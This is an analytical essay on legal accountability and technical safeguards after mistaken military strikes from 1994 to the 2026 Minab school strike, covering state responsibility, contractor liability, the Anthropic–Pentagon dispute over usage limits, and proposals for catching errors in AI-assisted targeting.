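On 14 April 1994, two American F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The pilots had mistaken the helicopters for Iraqi ones by sight. The crew of the AWACS radar aircraft controlling the area had earlier tracked the Black Hawks as friendly but did not warn the pilots. The helicopters were also sending the wrong identification friend or foe (IFF) code for that area, because nobody had told their crews to change it.

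The Air Force charged one of the pilots with 26 counts of negligent homicide and several of the AWACS officers with dereliction of duty. After preliminary hearings it tried only Captain Jim Wang, who had supervised the controllers, and a court-martial acquitted him in June 1995. General Fogleman, the Air Force chief of staff, then gave several officers critical evaluations and barred them from flying duties for at least three years. Scott Snook, an Army officer who wrote a book about the shootdown, found that no single person's failure explained it. He described a "practical drift", in which each unit had slowly departed from the written procedures in ways that made sense locally, until their practices no longer fitted together.

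On 3 October 2015, an American gunship attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew was looking for a different building, which the Taliban had seized. They had taken off in a hurry without the no-strike list, one of their data links had failed, and the coordinates they received led their sensors to an open field. They then picked the nearest large building that matched a spoken description. Before firing, the crew passed the hospital's coordinates to a headquarters that had the hospital on its no-strike list, but nobody there noticed the match in time.

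The military disciplined 16 people, including a general, with measures such as reprimands and removal from command, but charged no one with a crime. Its investigation found that some of them had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but it said the term "war crime" was typically reserved for intentional acts, as Kumar recounts.

On 29 August 2021, during the withdrawal from Kabul, a drone strike killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid group, and nine members of his family, seven of them children. Analysts had followed his white Toyota for about eight hours and mistaken ordinary stops and water containers for signs of a bomb plot. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, blamed confirmation bias and poor communication but found no violation of the law. In December 2021, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted his commanders' advice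 not to punish anyone.

| Strike | Deaths | Criminal charges | Discipline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Hawks, 1994 | 26 | Several officers charged, one tried and acquitted | Critical evaluations and flying bans |
| Kunduz hospital, 2015 | 42 | None | 16 people |
| Kabul, 2021 | 10 | None | None |

No court convicted anyone in any of the three cases. Three cases are too few to prove that the military has become more lenient, and they differ in important ways. The dead in 1994 were Americans, allied officers and Kurds working with them, which may have increased the pressure to bring charges. The Kunduz crew had broken existing written rules, so their superiors had specific violations to punish. In Kabul, the inspector general concluded that people had followed the process and reached the wrong answer, and the Pentagon treated that as a reason to punish nobody. The outcome therefore depended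 on what the process required as well as on how badly people had erred, and a force that requires few checks will seldom find that someone skipped one.

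## Can the state or the supplier be held responsible?

The pipe truck driver's family might do better with a claim against the state whose army fired the rocket than with a complaint against any one officer. International law treats the analyst, the operator and the commander as parts of the same state, so nobody has to work out which of them made the decisive mistake. Finding a court that will hear the claim is harder. A claim against the company that wrote the software would face different obstacles, some of which the US Supreme Court changed in April 2026.

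### Attribution, breach and reparation

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted 59 articles on state responsibility in 2001. They are not a treaty, but courts treat most of them as customary law. Under the *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (Centre for International Law, 2001), a state commits a wrongful act when an action or omission is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations.

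Conduct is easy to attribute to a state when its armed forces are involved. Article 4 covers every organ of the state, whatever its function or rank, so it applies to the Defense Intelligence Agency as much as to the ship that launches a missile. Article 7 also covers officials who exceed their authority or disobey instructions. The International Law Commission's commentary (2001) cites Additional Protocol I, which makes a party to a war responsible for "all acts" of its armed forces. A government therefore can't avoid responsibility by blaming an official's carelessness.

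A breach usually does not require a guilty mind either. The International Law Commission explains that, unless the rule in question requires one, the state's act matters "independently of any intention". The duty to verify a target does not require one. A prosecutor in the Minab case would need to find one person who knew that the building was a school, but a claimant against the United States could point out that one American analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 and that other American officials supplied the coordinates.

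According to Just Security, the United States considers an attack lawful if the attacker reasonably and in good faith believed the target was lawful. This defence depends on whose belief counts. The officer who approved the strike on the truck had good reason to believe what the screen showed. The army as a whole had less excuse, because engineers had tested its software only on open roads. If a court looked only at the officer, the problem of many hands would return and the state would benefit from it. One way to avoid this is to treat the failure to verify as a separate breach, as Just Security does.

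A state's other defenses are weak. Under Article 3, a state's own law cannot make a wrongful act lawful, so a finding that everyone followed procedure, like the one after the Kabul strike, would not settle whether the state acted wrongfully. A state also cannot use an unforeseen event as a defense if its own conduct helped cause that event.

A state responsible for a wrongful act must stop it, make full reparation and, where circumstances require, promise not to repeat it. Reparation can include restoring what was lost, compensation or "satisfaction", such as an apology. Reisman, in *Compensating Collateral Damage in Elective International Conflict*, takes the standard from a 1928 judgment, in which an international court said that the wrongdoer should undo the harm as completely as it can. Money cannot undo a child's death, but a guarantee of non-repetition could oblige the Pentagon to connect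 its analysts' notes to its target database. Posner and Sykes (2006), in *An Economic Analysis of State and Individual Responsibility under International Law*, compare state responsibility to an employer's liability for its staff, which gives the employer a reason to control them. The comparison fits Minab well, since no single analyst could have rebuilt the Pentagon's databases.

States sometimes have to pay for harm they cause in war. In 2022 the International Court of Justice ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for harm to people, property and the environment during a war that began in 1998. Abraham, in *Frameworks for Accountability*, notes that the court awarded lump sums without requiring proof of each injury, and that one judge thought the amounts were "snatched from thin air". The court also said it could shift the burden of proof to whichever state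 was better placed to establish a fact, which would help a claimant whose evidence is in the other state's classified files.

### Why do so few claims reach a court?

The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have consented. The United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s, and in 2018 it announced that it was ending the 1955 treaty under which Iran had been able to sue it. Iran therefore has no obvious way to bring a case over Minab. The families cannot bring a case to this court themselves. Abraham explains that the right to reparation belongs to their state, although the families are supposed to benefit in the end.

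State immunity blocks most claims in national courts. American law preserves the government's immunity against claims "arising out of the combatant activities" of its forces in wartime. Courts in other countries generally cannot hear such claims either. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting Italian courts hear cases about Nazi war crimes.

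Secrecy protects a state even where a court has jurisdiction, because a claimant needs to know what was in the target folder. Stewart and Ali reported that the Pentagon had still not released its Minab findings in July. Yet officials involved in the inquiry said some Pentagon staff had known within hours that the United States was responsible, according to a summary by the Chinese broadcaster CCTV on the news site ifeng (2026).

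States also settle claims without admitting fault. Iran sued the United States in 1989 over the downing of Iran Air Flight 655 and settled in 1996. The United States paid $61.8 million for the 248 Iranians who died, at $300,000 for each wage earner and $150,000 for each of the others, but did not accept legal liability. The families received compensation, which most do not, but the court never ruled on whether the attack was lawful, and no judge examined how the crew and the ship's systems had shared information.

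### Paying without a crime

In *War Torts*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2016) proposed a new kind of liability for such cases. She imagined an armed robot vessel that mistakes a cruise ship for a warship and sinks it. Nobody acted intentionally or recklessly, so nobody is guilty of a war crime. Domestic law has long dealt with such accidents through torts, civil wrongs for which the person responsible must pay. In this first version of her proposal, a "war tort" was a serious violation of the law of war for which the state would pay without anyone having to prove a crime.

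The later and much broader proposal, *War Torts* (Crootof, 2022), argues that states should also pay for civilian harm from lawful acts. Under existing law they owe nothing for such harm, "regardless of how many or how horrifically civilians are hurt". *Implementing War Torts* (Crootof, 2023) compares possible forums for these claims, including international tribunals, claims commissions, victims' funds and domestic courts.

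The broad version suits networks because a claimant would not have to show which part of the network failed. If a court decided that the strike on the truck was a reasonable and therefore lawful mistake, the driver's family would get no compensation under the present rules but could under Crootof's.

Abraham objects that this applies peacetime law to war without adapting it. In peacetime, people may not injure each other without consent or authority, so a dog bite is a wrong the owner must pay for, even though keeping the dog is allowed. The law of war permits some civilian deaths as collateral damage, and a court that ordered payment for those deaths as wrongs would contradict it. Abraham would allow only claims between states, and only for violations of that law. This is a good objection to calling every such death a wrong, but a state could still compensate families from a fund without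 admitting that it had done anything forbidden. Crootof allows for an administrative scheme of this kind alongside a court that decides fault, and Abraham accepts that the combination answers part of the criticism.

Liability might also do little to make states more careful. At the 1996 rates, compensation for the 157 people whom Airwars identified in Minab would total about $29 million (123 × $150,000 + 34 × $300,000, counting every adult as a wage earner). That is little compared with the cost of a campaign that struck 13,000 targets. Crootof doubts that payments would directly deter states, but expects the claims to produce better information about who dies and why.

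A bigger problem is that a war torts court would need the consent of the same states that now avoid being sued. The Minab strike was probably unlawful, so the existing rules already require reparation, but the families have no way to enforce them. The newest work on compensation, *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians* (Hathaway and Squires, 2026), also points out that civilians often receive nothing even after an unlawful attack.

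### When one state supplies the data and another fires

Suppose the radar aircraft and the fusion software in the truck case had belonged to one ally and the rocket battery to another. The state that fired would be responsible for the strike and would have to defend its decision to trust the track. It could argue that it could not feasibly have checked further, since allies often share a target's location but keep the sensor data behind it secret.

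The state that supplied the track would be harder to hold responsible. Under Article 16, a state is responsible for helping another commit a wrongful act only if it knows the circumstances, and under the International Law Commission's commentary it must also have intended to help. An ally that passes on a wrong label in good faith does not know the circumstances. The case against it would be much stronger if it had known that the truck was carrying pipe, or had kept supplying targets after learning that its partner never checked them. It might also have broken its own duty to take constant care if it was fighting in the war. Where two states are responsible for the same wrongful act, Article 47 allows a claim against each.

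In June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. The explosives inside destroyed much of the neighbourhood and killed at least 70 civilians. The Dutch had relied heavily on American intelligence, and a Dutch commission led by the former minister Winnie Sorgdrager criticised that dependence in 2025. The Netherlands paid for projects in the town rather than compensating each family. A coalition could reduce this problem by agreeing that every shared track must show its source, its age and any gaps, so the firing state would at least know what it was relying on.

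### Can victims sue the company?

American contractors have a defence that the Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine pilot drowned after a helicopter crash, and his father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outwards. The military had ordered that design. The Court held that a manufacturer is protected if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer warned the government about the dangers the manufacturer knew of. The defence generally does not cover a stock product or a feature the specifications did not mention.

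Some courts went further and barred almost any claim connected with combat. In 1992 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit by families of Flight 655's passengers against the United States and companies that had helped build Aegis.

In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp. et al* (2026), decided on 22 April, the U.S. Supreme Court narrowed the bar on suits against military contractors. A soldier had sued a contractor whose worker, a Taliban operative, built a bomb on an American base in Afghanistan in 2016. The Army blamed the contractor for failing to supervise the man. By six votes to three, the justices held that the suit could go ahead because the military had neither ordered nor authorised that failure. A claim must give way only if it really challenges the military's own decision. Justice Samuel Alito dissented, arguing that the contractor would blame the military anyway, demand sensitive documents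 and cross-examine commanders about wartime policy.

It is uncertain how this applies to targeting software. Suppose the army in the truck case had ordered a program to merge sensor reports but had not specified what it should do after a gap. The five-minute limit would then be the engineers' own choice, and *Boyle* would probably not protect their company. *Boyle* probably would protect the company if the army had approved the limit after a clear warning about villages. Software that changes every few weeks may never have had precise specifications. But the company could still argue that the family was really suing over the army's decision to fire. *Hencely* does not remove that argument, and Alito's warning about secret documents applies more strongly to a target folder than to the supervision of a worker.

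Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) predicts that contractors will reconsider their prices. The government may therefore pay for much of any new liability, though suppliers would still have more reason to test their products.

### Palantir and the old record

After the Minab findings emerged, a Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence, according to CCTV's summary. The headline *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine* attributes the strike to Palantir's AI, but the findings summarised in the article list excessive use of Maven as only one of several causes.

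Palantir is right that the data wasn't its own, since it came from the Defense Intelligence Agency, but its claim about identifying flaws is less convincing. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information, and Palantir's brochure for a related product might have given them that impression. A supplier that wants credit for its part in combat should also expect questions about it. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said in February 2026 that "our weapons software is in every combat situation I'm aware of", according to AFSC's *Palantir Technologies Inc*.

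The contract would show what Palantir owed the Pentagon. A brochure can advertise a feature without promising it for Maven, and the customer may have switched it off or never bought it. Training materials would show where the staff got their expectation. If Palantir's instructors encouraged it, the company shares the blame for the misunderstanding, but if officers assumed it, the Pentagon should have corrected them. Schwarz warned in remarks carried by MyJoyOnline that people who hand much of their critical thinking to software become reliant on it. Both the company and the Pentagon could foresee this reliance, so either could have insisted on an on-screen notice when nobody had checked a record against new evidence.

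### Who may restrict the model?

Palantir lets customers decide how to use its software. Anthropic wanted a say in how the military used its model, Claude. After the company set limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon responded with the supply-chain designation, the first for an American company, according to Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*.

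A supplier whose model runs inside another company's platform may not know how the model is being used. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said Palantir had told officials that Anthropic was asking whether its models had helped in the mission to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with any partner beyond routine technical matters.

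The case for the Pentagon is that an elected government, unlike a private company, answers for its wars. A firm that sells rockets has no veto over lawful targets. A commander also needs to know that, during an operation, a model will not refuse a task or start behaving differently after an update. The case for the supplier is that companies may ordinarily choose what they sell and on what terms, and that a developer may know better than the buyer where its model is unreliable. If the terms are clear beforehand, the government can refuse them and go to another supplier.

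These arguments are partly about different problems. The buyer knows in advance what a written limit on use forbids, but a supplier that can alter a model could surprise the buyer at any time. The Pentagon could remove much of the risk of unexpected changes by running a fixed version on its own servers, though this would also delay corrections and would not settle who sets the terms.

The courts have not settled the matter. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, accepting that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October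 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026).

Neither of Anthropic's limits would have prevented the Minab strike, because people approved the target. heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* also reports that a chatbot like Claude apparently played no decisive part in selecting it. Like the Pentagon's directive, a limit on fully autonomous weapons does not apply to software that only recommends targets.

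### Reviewing software that keeps changing

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States, which is not a party to the protocol, reviews its weapons under its own policy. A program that only ranks targets is not obviously a weapon, but it could count as a means or method of warfare when an army relies on it to plan attacks.

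The article also does not specify when a changed system counts as new. The Red Cross's 2006 guide to these reviews covers existing weapons whose function a state has altered. That test works for a missile with a new warhead, but a software update can change a system's results without changing its function, as when staff lower a cut-off score from eight to seven or replace one language model with another. If the Pentagon fields new models within 30 days of their release, as its AI strategy proposes, lawyers could not repeat a full review for each model without delaying it.

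A reviewer could instead attach conditions to the first approval. The reviewer could approve the fusion program for open country only, require engineers to repeat a fixed set of tests after every update, and have approval end automatically if the rate of mistaken identifications rose above an agreed level. Any change to the five-minute limit would then need new tests, and using the program in a village would need a new approval.

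A review of this kind covers how a system behaves in expected use, not whether each record in it is true. Lawyers examining Maven could not have discovered that one building on an old list had become a school, but they could have asked what the screen shows when someone has renewed a record's date without looking at the building.

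## How can errors be caught and a strike be stopped?

The date on a target record may be the day someone photographed the building or only the day someone opened the file. Armed forces can fix this fault by storing the two dates separately, and they can build other corrections into each stage of a strike. They have published almost no tests of such measures. Most of the evidence comes from accidents in which a safeguard was missing, which shows that something was needed but not that a given safeguard would have worked.

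### Where did each fact come from?

Provenance is the record of where a fact came from and how it reached its present form. For the building in Minab, it would have included the picture behind the label "naval base", its date, the name of the analyst who judged it, and the date of the last review. It would also have shown whether the last reviewer looked at a newer picture, and whether someone had copied the label from an older record.

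Knowing where information was copied from matters most to the officer who approves the strike. A target may arrive with a lawyer's clearance, confirmed coordinates and a damage estimate, all based on one old photograph. If the screen shows the source of each, the officer can see that they are not separate confirmations.

Systems can pass on uncertainty about a target in the same way. Suppose the analyst by the river was 90 per cent sure that the first truck was a launcher, and tests had shown that the fusion program picks the right vehicle after such a gap 70 per cent of the time. The chance that the truck leaving the village was the launcher is then about 63 per cent (0.9 × 0.7), but the officer saw only the word "launcher". So far, the case for showing such figures rests only on argument. The figures are no better than the tests behind them, and extra detail does not always make people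 more careful. In the Israeli experiment on targeting software, extra detail removed officers' reluctance to approve the software's targets.

### When should a record expire?

Each kind of target record needs its own expiry period. A bridge will still be a bridge in five years, but a building on a town street may change hands within a year, and a vehicle's identity can become doubtful within minutes. Only a new observation should restart the expiry period.

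The Pentagon already had a weaker version of this in the alerts that commanders reportedly bypassed before Minab. According to CNN's sources, as relayed by Common Dreams, officials received messages that the intelligence behind the target list "needed to be re-vetted". The episode is good evidence that a warning people can bypass may fail when they are in a hurry. The same problem occurs in medicine, where a 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug-safety alerts.

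A software lock would be harder to ignore because it would stop an expired target from being sent forward unless a named officer overrode it and wrote down why. If 400 of 1,000 targets had expired and each needed a half-hour check, 20 reviewers would need ten hours (400 × 0.5 ÷ 20). That is a long time once a war has begun but little during a build-up of several weeks. The New Arab reports that analysts could not update everything before the strikes on Iran started, so a lock would probably have kept some targets off the first day's list. No published trial shows whether officers would respect a lock or routinely override it with a stock reason such as "urgent".

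Staff also need somewhere to record disagreement. An analyst's doubt could stay attached to the target until someone other than the person who made the original judgement answers it. The 2019 note about Minab shows what can happen without such a rule. Still, getting a doubt to the right person isn't always enough. Captain Rogers of the Vincennes heard that the aircraft might be commercial and fired anyway. He had only minutes to decide, but an officer approving an attack on a building could be required to answer the doubt in writing.

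### Checking against something else

At least one check should use evidence that does not come from the target database. Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, cites legal scholar Marko Milanovic's point that journalists identified the Minab school from open sources alone, and concludes that the military could feasibly have done so too. However, the journalists already knew which building to look at and that something had gone wrong there. Their success shows that the evidence existed, but not how many mistakes a routine search of 1,000 targets would find.

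The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, describes dozens of changes that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made to Maven. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is used for military or civilian purposes. Staff also use more open-source information about civilian activity near targets, and Central Command has strengthened its procedures for updating planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

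These changes closely match the known faults at Minab. But Central Command does not appear to have published how many targets the new checks have flagged, how many of those it withdrew, or how many errors the checks missed. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that old or wrong intelligence could cause deadly mistakes.

### Can AI check AI?

The main argument for machine checks is that there may be too many targets for people to review. Christopher Maier, then the Pentagon's senior civilian official for special operations, said that a large war could involve thousands of strikes in an hour, too many for traditional ways of assessing civilian harm (SOFX). Software can also compare old and new pictures of every target, not only those a reviewer finds odd.

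Suppose that two of 1,000 targets are wrong, and that a program catches 90 per cent of wrong targets but also flags 5 per cent of correct ones. It will flag about 52 targets, of which 1.8 on average will be wrong. At half an hour each, people can examine all 52 in 26 working hours, compared with 500 for the full list, so even a mediocre program can save a lot of time. But reviewers will see about 28 false alarms for every real error, and may start dismissing the flags as they did the old warnings.

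The 90 per cent also depends on where the program gets its evidence. If it looks up a building's function in the same database as everyone else, it may catch almost none of the errors that come from that database. Another approval based on the same database also adds little, as the arithmetic of shared faults showed. A language model that summarises a target folder and then checks its own summary could repeat its mistake. Defense One (2026) argues that target acquisition at Minab was too fast for the command to verify targets against imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. A faster check would help with that problem only if it used the imagery.

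Public sources can also be incomplete or wrong. A village school may have no website, and an enemy could mark a barracks as a school on an online map. It makes sense to use public information to raise doubts about a target but not to dismiss them. A false "school" label would then lead to a half-hour check, and a missing label would leave the other checks in place.

An army could measure how much its checking program depends on the official database. Engineers could put known schools and clinics into a practice target list under false military labels, then count how many the program finds with and without access to that database. Nobody has publicly reported doing this for Maven. Until someone does, the evidence supports using AI to choose which targets people should examine more closely, but not treating an unflagged target as safe to strike.

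### What happened to the civilian-protection staff?

Someone has to review the 52 flagged targets, but the Pentagon has lost many of the people who specialised in this work. Its 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm had 11 objectives and 133 actions. By October 2024 the department had filled nearly all of the plan's 166 positions, according to CIVIC (2024), a group that works to protect civilians in war. NPR reported, in a story carried by Michigan Public (2026), that the teams helped commanders confirm that targets were military, contributed to no-strike lists, described where civilians were concentrated and suggested smaller weapons. It also reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the teams by 90 per cent.

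Hegseth cut the civilian-protection programme although senior officers had advised him to keep it, according to Rose and Allam (2026). Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* reports that the Pentagon also sent Congress a proposal for repeal in May 2025. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, later told the head of the Army, "You are in violation of the law right now". The Department of War Inspector General (2026) found that the department had made progress by February 2025 but had not fully implemented the plan. Just Security reads the findings as showing breaches of both Pentagon policy and federal law. The Department of War (2026) correctly states in its annual report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence that it kept the centre operating throughout the 2025 financial year, but the centre had nine people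 at the end of calendar year 2025.

Rose and Allam reported in August 2026 that criticism might lead to a partial restoration. The next month, however, the United States sent no delegation when a civilian-protection group it had co-founded met at NATO headquarters (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*).

It is hard to say how many lives the staff would have saved. Allam's *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (2026) reports that current and former officials told ProPublica the policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the past year. Their opinion is informed, but some of them worked on the programme. According to Turse, the centre had trained 212 people before the cuts, but that figure does not show whether the training worked. Madison Hunke of CIVIC told Turse that the centre had had "minimal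 time to show value". CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) reports the Pentagon's count for 2025. That count does not show what difference the staff would have made either, because deaths depend heavily on how many strikes a government orders. It also leaves out the attacks on boats in the Caribbean and Pacific.

### Showing what has broken

Once a strike is under way, the crew has to know which parts of the network still work. Each data link can send a short signal every few seconds, and the display can mark the link as down when the signals stop. The network can test identification friend or foe (IFF) by regularly querying an aircraft known to be friendly. If no reply arrives, the screen should show "IFF not working" beside every unidentified track and keep it there when the shift changes.

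The watch team on Gettysburg had no such notice, which is a strong reason to provide one. It is less certain that a crew under attack would act on it. An army or navy could test this cheaply by switching off a link during an exercise, without telling the crew, and recording how long they take to realize the link is down and what they do next.

### Who can call a halt?

On US Army firing ranges, anyone who sees a danger may call a cease-fire. A fleet at war can't fully copy this rule, because a mistaken halt could let a real missile through and an enemy who broke into the radio network could order false halts. But a delay of almost five minutes, like the one on the carrier Truman, is too long. A commander could authorize the holders of several specific posts to each stop an engagement. The halt would lapse after a minute unless the watch officer confirmed it.

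The order to stop must also reach the crew in time. Suppose a staff officer needs 20 seconds to recognise a mistake and 10 to speak, two operators in turn need 15 seconds each to pass the order on, and the crew needs 5 seconds to act. The halt takes 65 seconds, which is too long for a missile that flies for 60. If the staff officer can speak directly to the crew, the halt takes 35 seconds.

Operators can redirect only some weapons after firing them. Controllers can redirect recent versions of the Tomahawk in flight through a satellite link, and a crew guiding a bomb by laser can steer it into an empty field. An artillery rocket flying to fixed coordinates usually has no link to receive an order, so the last chance to save the truck driver came before the soldier fired. Planners who doubt a target could therefore choose a weapon they can redirect. This would work only if someone kept watching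 the target, and the argument is based on how the weapons work, not on results from combat.

### What should a unit do when its link fails?

A unit that loses contact can hold fire until the link returns or make its own decision. Both have a military cost.

| Unit that loses its link | Risk if it holds fire | Risk if it decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Air-defence battery with a possible missile approaching | The missile hits the people it was defending | It shoots down a friendly aircraft that others could have identified |
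| Rocket battery with an approved target | The enemy launcher escapes or fires on the bridge | It hits a target that headquarters has just cancelled |
| Armed drone without a crew | The enemy can disarm it by jamming the link | Software chooses a target and nobody can stop it |

A post on Duck of Minerva, a blog on international relations, argues that kill webs depend on sending a lot of data through networks that an enemy will jam. When the links fail, commanders have an incentive to put the sensor and weapon on one platform and let it shoot by itself. Processing data at the sensor reduces delay, but the sensor may then fail to pass on something a commander needs to know.

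The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy countered this pressure in one respect. It required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that a weapon that lost contact would attack only targets an operator had already selected. Those targets could still be out of date, though, and the rule did not cover crewed batteries.

A battery's crew may have good reason to fire. Suppose a missile that gets through would kill 20 soldiers, a mistaken shot would kill two airmen, and the interceptor always hits. Firing then means fewer expected deaths if the chance that the object is a missile is above one in eleven. This calculation leaves out the law, and the crew may badly misjudge the odds, as the isolated Patriot crew did in 2003. But it shows why a single rule would be a poor one for all units, since waiting an hour before striking a building usually does very little harm.

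Commanders can set different rules in advance for units that lose contact. Approval for a ground attack could lapse after ten minutes without contact. An isolated air-defence crew could keep the right of self-defence but use narrower criteria for what counts as a missile. Enemies tend to jam links just before they attack, so the crew may face real missiles when it has the least help in recognising friendly aircraft. There is little evidence on which default saves more lives. The Air Force's restriction on Patriot batteries in 2003 might have served as a trial of holding fire, but no missile arrived while it was in force.

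### What should the network keep?

A useful log records what each person's screen showed, which versions of the data and software produced it, and what the person did, all timed by the same clock. The Vincennes inquiry is the best evidence that logs work, because without the Aegis tapes, investigators might have accepted the crew's mistaken memory that the aircraft was diving. But the record had a gap, and people still argue about what the captain knew.

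AI makes it harder to trace an error to its cause. Airwars and The Independent asked Central Command whether AI had caused the error in a strike of 2 February 2024 that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. A spokesperson replied by referring to an internal investigation. A log that named the software behind each recommendation would let investigators answer such a question directly. The log would also contain secrets, so access would have to be limited, and it would not protect the first victim of a fault.

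Damage assessment can catch an error before it leads to another one. According to Cohen, the first two stages of the Minab assessment indicated within a week that the United States was responsible, so even the routine checks worked to that extent. The person assessing a strike should not belong to the team that nominated the target, and should check what the target was as well as whether the weapon hit it. An independent analyst might have seen the burning pipes and questioned whether there were any rockets.

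People on the ground are often the first to know about an error. In May 2026 Admiral Cooper said that the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals (The Intercept, 2026). The same day, the inspector general said the military had stopped funding a civilian-harm database that it could have used for this. A new data platform had been on track for first use on 1 October 2025. Airwars confirmed 157 names in Minab from public sources, which shows that corroboration is possible, though it took months. Local reports can also be mistaken or be propaganda, so staff have to check them like any other source.

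*America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), by Brian Hudson, points out that no rule requires the Pentagon, after grave civilian harm, to pause, allow an independent audit and account publicly for what happened. Stopping a whole campaign would give the enemy time to recover and a reason to stage incidents. A narrower rule would suspend strikes only on targets that share the suspected fault, such as buildings whose last recorded picture is more than five years old. That would have been feasible after Minab, where investigators suspected within days that old data was the cause.

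The final job is to correct every copy of the false record. A wrong label may sit in the military's authoritative database, Maven, an ally's system, a printed target folder and a summary written by a language model. Provenance also helps with this job, because staff who know where each copy came from can send a correction after it and ask for confirmation. No public evidence shows how well the Pentagon does this. Maven's new checks can flag an outdated entry, but Maven cannot correct the authoritative databases. If an analyst fixes a label in Maven and nobody fixes it in the source database, the next update could bring the old label back.
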